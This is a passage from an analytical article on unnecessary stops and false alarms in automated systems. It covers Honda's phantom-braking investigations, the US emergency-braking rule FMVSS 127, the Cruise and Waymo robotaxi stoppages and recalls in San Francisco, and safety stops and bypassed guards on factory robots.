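NHTSA opened its first investigation into Honda's automatic emergency braking (AEB) in February 2022 and upgraded it in 2024 to an engineering analysis, which The Independent describes as the last step before the agency can seek a recall. The analysis covers nearly three million vehicles, the CR-V from model years 2017 to 2022 and the Accord from 2018 to 2022. By then, NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Reports from all sources, including Honda, involved 47 crashes and 93 incidents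 with injuries.

A second investigation concerns the Honda Insight and Passport. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) upgraded it to an engineering analysis in January 2025.

| Case | Vehicles | Complaints | Alleged crashes | Outcome or latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2021 software update | 11,728 | 39, to Tesla | 0 | Recalled and corrected, 2021 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Y, cruise control | 695,000 | 1,182, to NHTSA | 0 | Closed without action, June 2026 |
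| Honda CR-V and Accord | About 3 million | 1,294, to NHTSA | 47, from all sources | Engineering analysis, 2024; software update, July 2026 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 106, to NHTSA | 3 | Engineering analysis, January 2025 |

In both investigations, Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the system and its limits. Many owners said that dealers either could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. A mechanic on a test drive is unlikely to meet the combination of bridge, sunlight and speed that triggers the braking. The braking can also be normal, in that the system is working as designed, even when the driver sees no danger. Lees and Lee would call this an unnecessary alarm rather than a false one, but it makes the driver behind brake just as hard.

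Honda later changed the software. On 24 July 2026, Honda told dealers in its *Product Update* (2026) that "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration in 2018–20 Accords and 2017–19 CR-Vs, and offered an update that takes about 20 minutes to install. A week later, a second version of Honda's *Product Update* (2026) dropped that phrase and described the update as a way to "enhance driver experience" by changing when the car slows down and by how much. Both documents list the same minimum software versions for each model, so Honda seems to have changed only its description of the update.

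Blank (2026) told dealers in *Product Update* to expect Honda to begin notifying owners in late August. The update leaves out the later model years under investigation, and no recall appears to have followed by early December. Honda also does not state in its bulletins how much the new software reduces false braking or whether it brakes later for real obstacles, though it probably does if the engineers only raised a threshold.

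Honda defended the system in court before it issued the update. According to *Honda Wins Phantom Braking Lawsuit Trial*, the company told a federal jury that no such system can be perfect, that an imperfect one still prevents crashes, and that the owner's manual lists its limits. It also said that owners who had stopped driving their cars could have disabled the system with a button. The jury rejected the contract claims on 31 March 2026 but deadlocked on a claim under California consumer law, according to Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026). The verdict did not settle whether the software had a safety defect, which is a question for NHTSA. The button is also a crude remedy because it turns off correct automatic braking too.

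### Which systems drivers switch off

Few drivers seem to use that button. IIHS researchers have checked which systems were on in cars that owners brought to dealerships for service. Of 184 Hondas with both forward-collision and lane-departure warnings, all but one had the forward warning on, but only about a third had the lane warning on. In a wider 2016 survey of nearly 1,000 cars of several makes, forward systems were on in 93% and lane systems in 51%.

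The difference is plausibly due to lane warnings being more of a nuisance. A basic lane warning sounds whenever the car crosses a line without signalling, and drivers often do that on purpose, for example to give a cyclist more room. For most of these alerts, the driver already knows the car is crossing the line. Forward warnings are much rarer and often come when the gap to the vehicle ahead really is closing.

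A general dislike of driver aids cannot explain the Honda figures, because both warnings were in the same cars. Other explanations are harder to rule out. Drivers may think hitting the car in front is the greater danger. Some cars turn forward systems back on at every start, so a driver who switches the system off on each trip could still arrive at a dealership with it on. Cars that go to dealerships also tend to be newer, and their owners may not have decided which settings they prefer.

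In a later IIHS survey, lane systems were on in nearly nine out of ten cars. By then, more of them nudged the steering wheel instead of beeping, which should annoy drivers less. But carmakers had also made many systems harder to switch off, by moving the control into a menu or turning the system back on each time the car started. The increase is consistent with the idea that drivers switch off systems that annoy them, but does not prove it, since drivers may leave a system on only because switching it off is too much trouble.

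These surveys suggest that false braking is too rare to make most drivers disable AEB. They provide little information about the minority whose cars brake repeatedly at the same bridge. They also don't show whether drivers act on the warnings, a question for laboratory experiments.

### Crashes prevented and crashes caused

AEB prevents a large share of rear-end crashes. In police-reported crash data, IIHS found that cars with only a forward-collision warning hit the vehicle ahead 27% less often than cars with neither system. Cars with both the warning and AEB did so 50% less often, and their rear-end crashes with injuries fell by 56%. A later study by carmakers and NHTSA also found a reduction of about half.

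These figures cover crashes in which the equipped car hits the one in front. False braking mainly causes crashes in which another driver hits the equipped car from behind, so those crashes have to be counted separately.

The Honda CR-V and Accord case allows a rough comparison. At the national rate used above, three million cars without AEB would run into the vehicle ahead about 18,000 times a year. If AEB halved that number, it would prevent about 9,000 crashes a year. The 47 alleged crashes occurred over several years. Even if the true number were 100 times as high, it would be about half the number of crashes prevented in one year.

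The comparison favours Honda in some respects. The 50% reduction is an average over other cars, and Honda's system may perform worse. A sudden stop on a motorway could also cause a more serious crash than the typical rear-end collision, which happens in slow traffic. But these corrections would have to be very large to reverse the result, so a driver with an ordinary AEB system is almost certainly safer with it on.

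The threshold could still be in the wrong place. Most of the benefit comes from braking when a collision is obvious, while the false braking comes from doubtful cases. A manufacturer might be able to keep the system from braking for the most doubtful objects and lose very little of the benefit. Making the system more sensitive could add many false stops for each extra crash it prevents, and the argument over the US braking rule is about this possibility.

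### A rule that tests both errors

NHTSA proposed a mandatory standard in 2023, in its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, and adopted it in 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. It is far stricter than the voluntary pledge. The car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 mph, and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Perez (2026) explains in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that AEB must also operate at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

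Two further tests check for false braking. In one, the car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two parked cars. The system fails if it adds braking of 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more. A car that lost 15 mph in two seconds, in the middle of the range that Tesla drivers reported, would brake at about 0.34 g and fail, but one that lost 10 mph in three seconds would pass.

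The tests for false braking are much weaker than the tests for stopping. They cover only two scenes, neither with a bridge or a shadow. A few test runs can also miss all but the most frequent errors. A system that braked falsely at one steel plate in ten would still have a 35% chance of passing all ten runs. When NHTSA proposed the rule, it acknowledged that the two tests were a baseline and could not rule out false braking. A manufacturer that designed only for the tests would therefore have good reason to make its system more sensitive.

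The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, objected to the requirement to avoid all contact at up to 62 mph. It argued that cars would have to brake far earlier than drivers expect, and that following drivers would hit them. The calculation above supports the claim about earlier braking, since stopping from 62 mph means braking while the driver still has time to steer away. It is much less clear how many extra collisions would follow, because an alert driver rarely waits until a second before impact to change lanes, and the drivers behind may have AEB too.

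NHTSA maintained that its own tests had shown the standard was achievable with several years' notice. In its formal reply to the objections, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the agency clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in one pedestrian test, but denied the other requests. The industry's challenge in a federal appeals court is on hold, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

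The agency has since moved closer to the carmakers' position on timing, proposing on 24 November 2026 to delay the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. These failures to avoid contact do not themselves show that the rule would cause false braking. Perez reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the extension "an unnecessary delay". The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA makes the proposal final.

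The agency is also asking the public for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops. Without such data, nobody can apply the cost rule to FMVSS 127, because there is an estimate of the lives the standard would save but none of the crashes it would cause. Manufacturers hold the best evidence. In the CR-V and Accord investigation, NHTSA asked Honda for the thresholds for each stage of braking, the conditions under which a driver's actions override the braking, and any requirements Honda had set for the false-positive rate and the ROC curve, but Honda's answers are confidential.

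## Robotaxis stopped in San Francisco traffic

When a robotaxi stops needlessly, for a shadow for example, it has no driver to press the accelerator and carry on. It stays put until its software finds a way forward, a remote worker answers its request for help, or someone comes to drive it away. Meanwhile, it may block a junction, with other robotaxis waiting behind it. Two companies have run large robotaxi fleets in San Francisco, and both have had serious trouble getting their cars to choose correctly between stopping and moving.

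### Cruise's braking and the 2023 crash

In December 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation (PE22-014) into Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The agency had reports of Cruise cars braking too hard, and in three cases the road user behind then hit the car. It also had reports of cars becoming immobilised in traffic, which could strand passengers in a live lane and obstruct emergency vehicles. NHTSA closed the case in August 2024, after Cruise recalled nearly 1,200 cars to change their software.

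By then a Cruise car had badly injured someone by moving when it should have stayed still. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. The Cruise software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to leave the traffic lane. The car pulled over, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 mph.

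Pulling over is usually a better minimal risk condition than stopping in the lane, but in this crash pulling over caused some of the harm. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so they would stay stopped after a similar crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

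In Waymo's best-known failure in San Francisco, its cars stayed still for too long. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the area without power between noon and 11 PM.

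Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases the software is unsure about the junction, so as a fallback the car asks a person in remote assistance to check that it is safe to proceed. The car stays stopped until it gets an answer.

This arrangement worked for the first few hours. At about 5 PM the number of requests rose far above normal and answers took longer, so some cars waited at dark junctions on already congested streets. At about 5:55 PM Waymo suspended its service and began parking cars or calling them back to depots. It had started returning some cars at about 3 PM, but only because its own facilities had lost power. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

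The head of San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management gave a different account of the early hours, telling a hearing on 2 March 2026 that problems with the robotaxis began almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Both accounts could be true, because a few blocked streets would matter to a dispatcher long before Waymo's figures showed a surge in requests.

The same hearing helps explain why Waymo took nearly an hour to suspend the service. A company manager said its usual procedure was to let passengers finish their trips. Waymo decided to clear the streets around the time PG&E's estimates for restoring power proved too optimistic. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* notes that the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had also asked Waymo's chief executive to remove the cars.

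### What 1,593 stops means

The commission requires companies to count "stoppage events", which are stops of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo recorded 1,593 of them in the affected area between noon and 11 PM. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo staff or others had to retrieve the rest manually.

The figure counts stops, but SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mistakenly described it as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The 829 cars in the area averaged just under two stops each.

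Waymo attributes some of the stops to erratic driving by other people, congestion, or ordinary situations such as waiting behind a stationary vehicle, rather than to dark signals. The company's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all the long stops had happened at those crossings, more than three quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop.

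That record is respectable for a single car but poor for a whole city. Each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes, so together they add up to at least 53 hours. The true total is probably much higher, but Waymo has not published the durations. At the March hearing, its representatives declined to tell the supervisors, who are San Francisco's legislators, how long its cars had obstructed traffic. The 96% figure doesn't show how long the stops lasted, since a car that blocked a junction for 40 minutes and then drove off counts as a stop resolved without retrieval.

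The number of these that were nuisance stops is also unknown. If the remote assistant looked at the junction and simply told the car to go, the car could probably have gone without help. Waymo has not published how often that happened. It told the commission that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the help was needed. Outsiders also cannot compare the blackout with an ordinary Saturday. Waymo at first claimed that the blackout figure was confidential and disclosed it three weeks later, but continued to claim that the stoppage data in its quarterly reports was confidential.

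### Ambulances, fire crews and a busy telephone line

According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered the emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. At least 63 cars had to be retrieved by hand, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. Waymo knew of two cases of police or fire crews moving a car themselves, and declined to speculate about the wider effect on emergency work.

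The city also struggled to reach the company. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent long periods on hold, including 53 minutes on one call. The mayor reached a senior executive almost at once through his own contacts. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood compared the wait with the 30-second limit that he said state law sets. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, acknowledged at the hearing that the company "did not perform well" in this respect.

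SFCTA reports that the surge in requests from the cars also delayed answers on the hotline. This made the stops more harmful, because a dispatcher on the hotline would have known which of the waiting cars was blocking an ambulance. Without that information, staff may well have spent their time on cars that weren't blocking anyone.

Waymo's accounts don't include the time city emergency staff spend helping to retrieve its stopped cars. The head of emergency management said that her staff had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars, at the expense of urgent calls. When a company decides how readily its cars should stop, it will tend to count its own lost fares and recovery costs but not the harm to the city when a stopped car blocks an ambulance.

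### How one cause overloads the helpers

A hypothetical example shows how a fleet can go from running smoothly to jammed within minutes. Suppose that 800 robotaxis each send one request for help every two hours, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds to answer. The fleet then sends about seven requests a minute. Twenty agents can answer 40 a minute, so they are idle more than 80% of the time. Each car loses 30 seconds every two hours, or 0.4% of its time, so these figures give a designer little reason to reduce the number of requests.

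If a power cut raises the total to 50 requests a minute, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the newest must wait five minutes for an answer. If the total rises 20% higher, to 60 a minute, 400 cars are waiting after 20 minutes and the newest must wait ten minutes, twice as long.

If requests fall back to 30 a minute when the surge ends, the agents need another 20 minutes to clear the 200 waiting cars. To clear them in ten minutes while requests continued at 50 a minute, the company would need 35 agents.

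This weakness would never show up in ordinary busy spells. If the cars sent their seven requests a minute independently of one another, the chance of more than 40 arriving in a minute would be practically zero. But dark signals, like heavy rain or a large crowd, affect hundreds of cars at once. Behaviour that causes little disruption in one car becomes very disruptive when a single cause triggers it across the whole fleet.

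Real queues are more complicated than the example. A waiting car sends no further requests, so the queue levels off before it takes in every car. But waiting cars also create congestion, which can stop other cars and lead to more requests. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who commented on Uber's test figures, noticed pictures from the blackout in which robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars before others, which is difficult if the software treats every car as a separate case.

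Smith suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly could cause longer delays than the shortage of agents alone. Before Waymo gave its explanation, he also suggested that the power cut might have brought down the wireless network, or that the cars might have rejected the agents' advice. Waymo later reported a backlog, which supports the overload explanation but does not show how well the company managed its queue.

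Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. A recall that month covered 3,067 of its cars, or roughly 44 for each assistant if all were on duty. The 829 cars that entered the blackout area came to about 12 per assistant. Whether that is too few assistants depends on how often cars send requests and how long assistants take to answer, and Waymo has published neither figure.

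In the cost rule, the cost of a false stop depends on how busy the agents are. A request sent when they are idle stops the car for half a minute, while one sent behind 200 others stops it for more than five minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. A threshold that suits idle agents is far too low when the queue is that long.

A company could raise the threshold for requesting help as the queue lengthens, so that cars send requests only when uncertainty is high. Cars would then proceed without help in more uncertain situations whenever agents were scarce, which is worrying if the event that overloaded the agents has also made the streets more dangerous. The company could also have cars find a parking space before requesting help, or stop sending them into an area where requests are increasing.

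### What Waymo changed

In its blog post, Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. Waymo therefore chose the original setting itself, when it had few cars and an unnecessary request did little harm.

Waymo's main change was to give the cars information about power cuts. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there send fewer requests about dark signals. Waymo says this lets the cars cross "more decisively". It also set up an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so it can respond sooner than it did in December.

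Marking the outage region gives the car extra information as well as moving a threshold. A single dark signal might mean a local fault, a view blocked by a lorry or a camera problem, and a careful driver would want to know which. If the whole district has lost power, the outage becomes a much more likely explanation, and the car has good reason to go ahead on the same camera image. Like a better sensor, the extra information can reduce needless stops without a matching increase in misses. The benefit depends on an accurate map of the outage, and sending fewer requests also means that the car's decisions are checked less often.

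Waymo told the supervisors that it had also improved training for its hotline staff and created a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. Another idea raised at the hearing was to pay workers from companies such as DoorDash, a delivery service, to help stalled cars. Waymo would not say when it would have more staff to answer requests. It has published no figures on how its cars perform in a blackout with the update.

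Another jam, with a different common cause, followed seven months later, on 4 July 2026, when crowds gathered to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. More than 30 Waymo cars became stuck in the only parking area for the show, and by the end of the evening others were stopped in traffic lanes, trapping the city's shuttle buses. In a letter to the state about the jam, quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), the mayor argued that regulating for typical conditions "is no longer enough".

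An update about power cuts could not have helped with the fireworks. Sam Gebler, president of the firefighters' union, told KQED that the cars sometimes travel in a long line, and that when the first cannot determine how to proceed, the rest stop behind it and block the road. This can happen in any unfamiliar situation the first car cannot handle.

### Cars that kept moving

Over the same period, Waymo repeatedly recalled its cars for the opposite error, driving on when they should have stopped. The table lists five recalls, which Waymo carried out by changing software or restricting where the cars could drive.

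| Recall | Cars | What the cars did | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Set off again before a bus had switched off its red lights or folded its stop arm | New software |
| Flooded roads, April 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed down for deep water but did not stop | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed into construction zones | New software |
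| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes | No freeway driving while Waymo develops a remedy |
| Hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand | New software |

The school-bus fault came directly from an effort not to obstruct other road users. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says its software has features that keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was holding up the bus and moved off to let it through. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

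The company finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025, but the problem may have continued. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall on 6 November 2026 because most of the incidents reported to it had happened after the company finished the installation, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

The recall over flooded roads followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at a lower speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) gives no cause. The fault affected faster roads, where stopping in the lane is more dangerous, so the software may have been balancing that danger against the risk from the water. A better detector would not have helped, because the car detected the water but responded to it wrongly.

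As an interim measure, Waymo kept its cars away from places and weather with a higher risk of flooding. In May it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather (SFist, 2026). This is a very coarse fallback, because it also took cars out of service that would never have encountered a flood.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed freeway lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

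Waymo stopped freeway trips, began updating its software on 16 June and resumed the trips on 25 June. The new software recognised construction zones better and gave them more weight. It also slowed the car whenever it detected that the car might be in one. An unnecessary slowdown does less harm than an unnecessary stop, so the car can slow down on weaker evidence.

The changes did not prevent further incidents in closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

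The next day a Waymo car tried to pass a traffic break, in which police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes of a freeway to hold traffic back from a hazard ahead. The robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that human drivers who have never seen a traffic break still tend to slow down and stay behind the police cars.

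California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, then barred Waymo from all the state's freeways. The order took effect on 11 November, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The DMV called the freeway trips an "imminent hazard" to the public because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working, Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported. Waymo also paused its freeway trips elsewhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

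On 19 November Waymo filed the two recalls for closed lanes and for junctions where a person directs traffic (date inferred from The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). It had already fixed the fault with hand signals. The freeway ban was still in place at the end of the month.

The evidence does not support the idea that Waymo overcorrected after the blackout and made its cars too bold. The school-bus fault appeared three months before the blackout. The three filings that describe a mechanism or a response do not mention the update on power cuts, and they concern buses, water and construction zones rather than dark traffic signals. Waymo also opened its freeway service around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix only in 2025, so its cars were encountering many more closed lanes than before.

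The recalls show a practical difficulty with asking for fewer confirmations in a blackout. A car that crosses dark junctions without asking a person needs to recognise when an officer is telling it to wait. Police had to direct traffic by hand at San Francisco junctions during the December outage, and the cars were later recalled for faulty responses to hand signals.

The broader restrictions also carry safety risks. Waymo told the March hearing that its cars had 88% fewer serious-injury crashes in San Francisco than human drivers. If that figure is roughly right and applies to these trips, passengers who switch to ordinary cars while Waymo's are off the road face more danger. However, the figure covers only crashes and leaves out any harm caused when an ambulance arrives 40 minutes late.

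### Rules for a stopped robotaxi

In the summer of 2026, federal officials first treated obstruction of emergency services as an industry-wide problem. In an open letter to driverless-car developers on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described a clear pattern of interference with police and other first responders. Some cars had driven into active emergency scenes, and others had blocked ambulances and firefighters. The letter named no company. Jonathan Morrison, who wrote it, rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and told developers to attend meetings by the end of the month to present their solutions.

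*NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that first responders had complained to regulators that the robotaxis, particularly Waymo's, were "backsliding". In Austin, for example, a video showed a Waymo car blocking a street that emergency crews were trying to use to reach a mass shooting. These complaints do not show whether the cars had become worse per mile or there were simply more of them.

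NHTSA's letter set no limit on how often or how long a robotaxi may block a road. In its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency says it has begun work on performance standards for automated driving and on its first major guidance to developers since 2017. Until these are finished, it can demand recalls for safety defects, but it has no agreed measure of an acceptable stop.

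San Francisco can do little by itself because the state regulates robotaxis. The DMV revised its rules on 28 April 2026, expanding the data it collects and its enforcement tools, according to California State Assembly (2026). Lurie wants the state to go further and make companies prove, before deployment, that their cars can handle large crowds and changed traffic patterns. Waymo has argued against new rules in response to the blackout. It told the utilities commission that its cars recognised the dark signals in the vast majority of cases and that it had already identified the improvements needed.

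Smith has argued for about four years that the definition of a minimal risk condition, which now accepts almost any stop, should include a minimum standard. He would classify a car by what it does while it waits for remote assistance. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a proper minimal risk condition, it qualifies as Level 4. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better classification. A Level 3 system relies on a person who is ready to take over when asked, and a robotaxi has no such person on board.

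The test would flag many of the stops that Waymo described in December. Human drivers take turns at a dark signal, so they would not wait there for several minutes. The test would not flag a car that was stuck behind a stationary lorry. Somebody would have to examine individual stops to tell the two apart, and a company that expected to report its stops would have good reason to record why each one happened.

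A floor could also do harm if it effectively required cars to keep out of the way. Cruise's car injured a woman further by leaving the lane, and Waymo's cars passed school buses because the software put too much weight on not obstructing the buses. Exceptions for crashes, school buses and police officers would be easy to write, but Cruise's software would not have applied one correctly because it had misclassified the crash.

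It is safer for the obligation to apply before the car is in anybody's way. A car that was uncertain about the next junction could look for a place at the kerb before asking for help, much as the simulated drone crossed the road only when it had somewhere to land. On a street with no free kerb, it would have to keep driving or stop in the lane, so a company would also need to withdraw its cars before the streets filled up. Smith and another law professor, Matt Wansley, have called for companies and local officials to plan together for lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and blocked roads. In December, Waymo responded to the jam by clearing the streets, starting about 55 minutes after its cars' requests for help surged.

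## Safety stops and bypassed guards on factory machines

An unnecessary stop by a factory robot mostly reduces output, whereas a stopped robotaxi can block an ambulance. Safety standards can therefore require a factory robot to stop whenever a person comes too close. But the people who work beside the robot lose time at every stop, and unlike a robotaxi's passengers, they can often disable the monitor that triggers the stops.

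### How far away a person has to be

Most industrial robots work inside a fence with an interlock, a switch on the gate that stops the robot when somebody opens it. Where people need frequent access, sensors can replace part of the fence. A light curtain is a row of light beams between two posts, and the robot stops when anything breaks a beam. A laser scanner sweeps a beam across the floor and measures the distance to whatever reflects it, so an engineer can draw zones around the robot and choose how the robot responds when something enters each one.

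Light curtains and scanners trigger a protective stop, which halts the robot but keeps its place in the program so that it can resume. If a person could walk through a light curtain and stand undetected on the other side, somebody has to check the area and press a reset button before the robot restarts. A scanner that covers the whole danger area can let the robot restart by itself once the area is clear.

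In speed and separation monitoring, the robot continually compares its distance from the nearest person with the distance it would need to stop in time. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share their workspace with people, sets out the calculation. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, took over its contents. In simplified form, the required distance is

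S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + M

where

- v_h is the person's walking speed, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person
- T_r is the time the sensors and controls take to react
- T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop
- B is the distance the robot covers while braking
- M is a set of margins for errors in the measured positions and for how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it.

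If a robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then 0.3 seconds to stop, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 metres before it is still. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels 0.1 metres during the reaction time and, in this example, another 0.15 metres while braking. Margins of 0.3 metres bring the total to 1.19 metres, or about 1.2.

Suppose there is a walkway 1 metre from the robot. Everyone who uses it comes within 1.2 metres, so the robot stops each time. The formula assumes the person might turn at any moment and walk straight at the robot, which almost nobody does. Nearly all of these are therefore nuisance stops, even though the sensor measured the distance correctly and the robot followed its rule.

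The table shows what happens if the designer changes the speed or the layout, assuming the robot brakes equally hard at every speed. Under that assumption, halving the speed halves the stopping time and cuts the braking distance to a quarter.

| Design | Distance at which the robot stops | Effect of a person on the walkway |
|---|---|---|
| Robot at 1 m/s, walkway 1 m away | 1.19 m | Robot stops |
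| Robot always at 0.5 m/s | 0.79 m | None, but the robot is always slow |
| Walkway moved to 1.3 m | 1.19 m | None |
| Robot slows to 0.5 m/s when a person is within 1.2 m | 0.79 m | Robot runs at half speed |

The graded slowdown works because the robot can react and slow to half speed in 0.25 seconds. In that time, a person walking straight towards it moves from 1.2 metres away to 0.8, and by then the robot is slow enough to stop within that shorter distance.

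Slowing the robot instead of stopping it can save a lot of working time. A person on the walkway is within 1.2 metres of the robot for less than a second, so the robot loses about half a second of work with each slowdown. If 40 people pass in an hour, it loses about 20 seconds. If every pass caused a full stop and a worker took 30 seconds to come over and press reset, it would lose 20 minutes. An automatic restart would avoid most of that loss by shortening each recovery.

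A mobile robot carries its scanner, and its stop zone has to cover at least its stopping distance, so designers make the zone longer at higher speeds. In a narrow aisle, a zone that is slightly too wide will touch the shelving and stop the robot even though nobody is there.

The standard sets the formula, but the company that installs the robot chooses the speed, sensors and layout. A cautious installer can add generous margins at no cost to itself, because the factory bears the cost of lost output.

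### How often workers bypass guards

The fullest evidence comes from Germany, where accident insurers inspect workplaces as well as paying claims. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* ("Tampering with protective devices on machines", 2006) reports two surveys of metalworking firms that Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues carried out for the HVBG, the insurers' federation, now part of the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV).

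In one survey, 940 people completed a short questionnaire, handed out largely at the insurers' training centres. About 65% of them were inspectors or company safety specialists. In the other survey, inspectors filled in a detailed form, with the machine's operator where possible, when they found a bypassed device on a visit or heard about one. This produced 202 cases.

*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports that its 940 respondents estimated, on average, that 37% of protective devices were out of action, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. The company safety specialists, who presumably knew their own machines best, gave a lower average of just under a third. The researchers relied on estimates because they considered a full count impractical. The metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 firms.

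A newer survey, which DGUV's research institute ran between 2020 and 2022, appears to show an improvement. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals, estimated that 27.2% of machines had a bypassed safeguard, 10% permanently and the rest only for certain tasks. More than half also believed the practice had declined over ten years.

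But the earlier figure is the share of devices bypassed in metalworking, while the later one is the share of machines in all industries. For wood and metal companies alone, the later estimate was 39.6% of machines. The share of devices bypassed could still have fallen somewhat, because a machine with four guards counts as bypassed if only one of them is. The newer survey also recruited people through trade fairs, journals and social media, which may have attracted those who had already encountered the problem.

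British research also suggests that bypassing guards is common, but it gives no comparable figure. *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* (2013) describes a two-year project on computer-controlled machine tools for the country's safety regulator. The project drew attention to poor machine design. SHP Online reported that findings cited by the regulator implied that defeating interlocks was widespread in British engineering.

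None of this gives a rate for robots. The 2006 cases mainly involved machining centres, presses, and computer-controlled mills and lathes, and the newer survey did not ask about robots separately. The nearest evidence is the newer survey's breakdown by type of safeguard. In that survey, 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, such as interlocked doors, 32% said the same of fixed guards, such as fences, and 15% said the same of light barriers, pressure-sensitive mats and similar devices.

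DGUV attributes the low figure of 15% to people finding these devices less of a hindrance. A light barrier leaves the view clear and requires nobody to open a door. It may also be harder to bypass, or more common on machines that need little attention. A scanner beside a busy walkway could be much more annoying than the average device in this group, so the figure is weak evidence about robots.

### How many accidents follow

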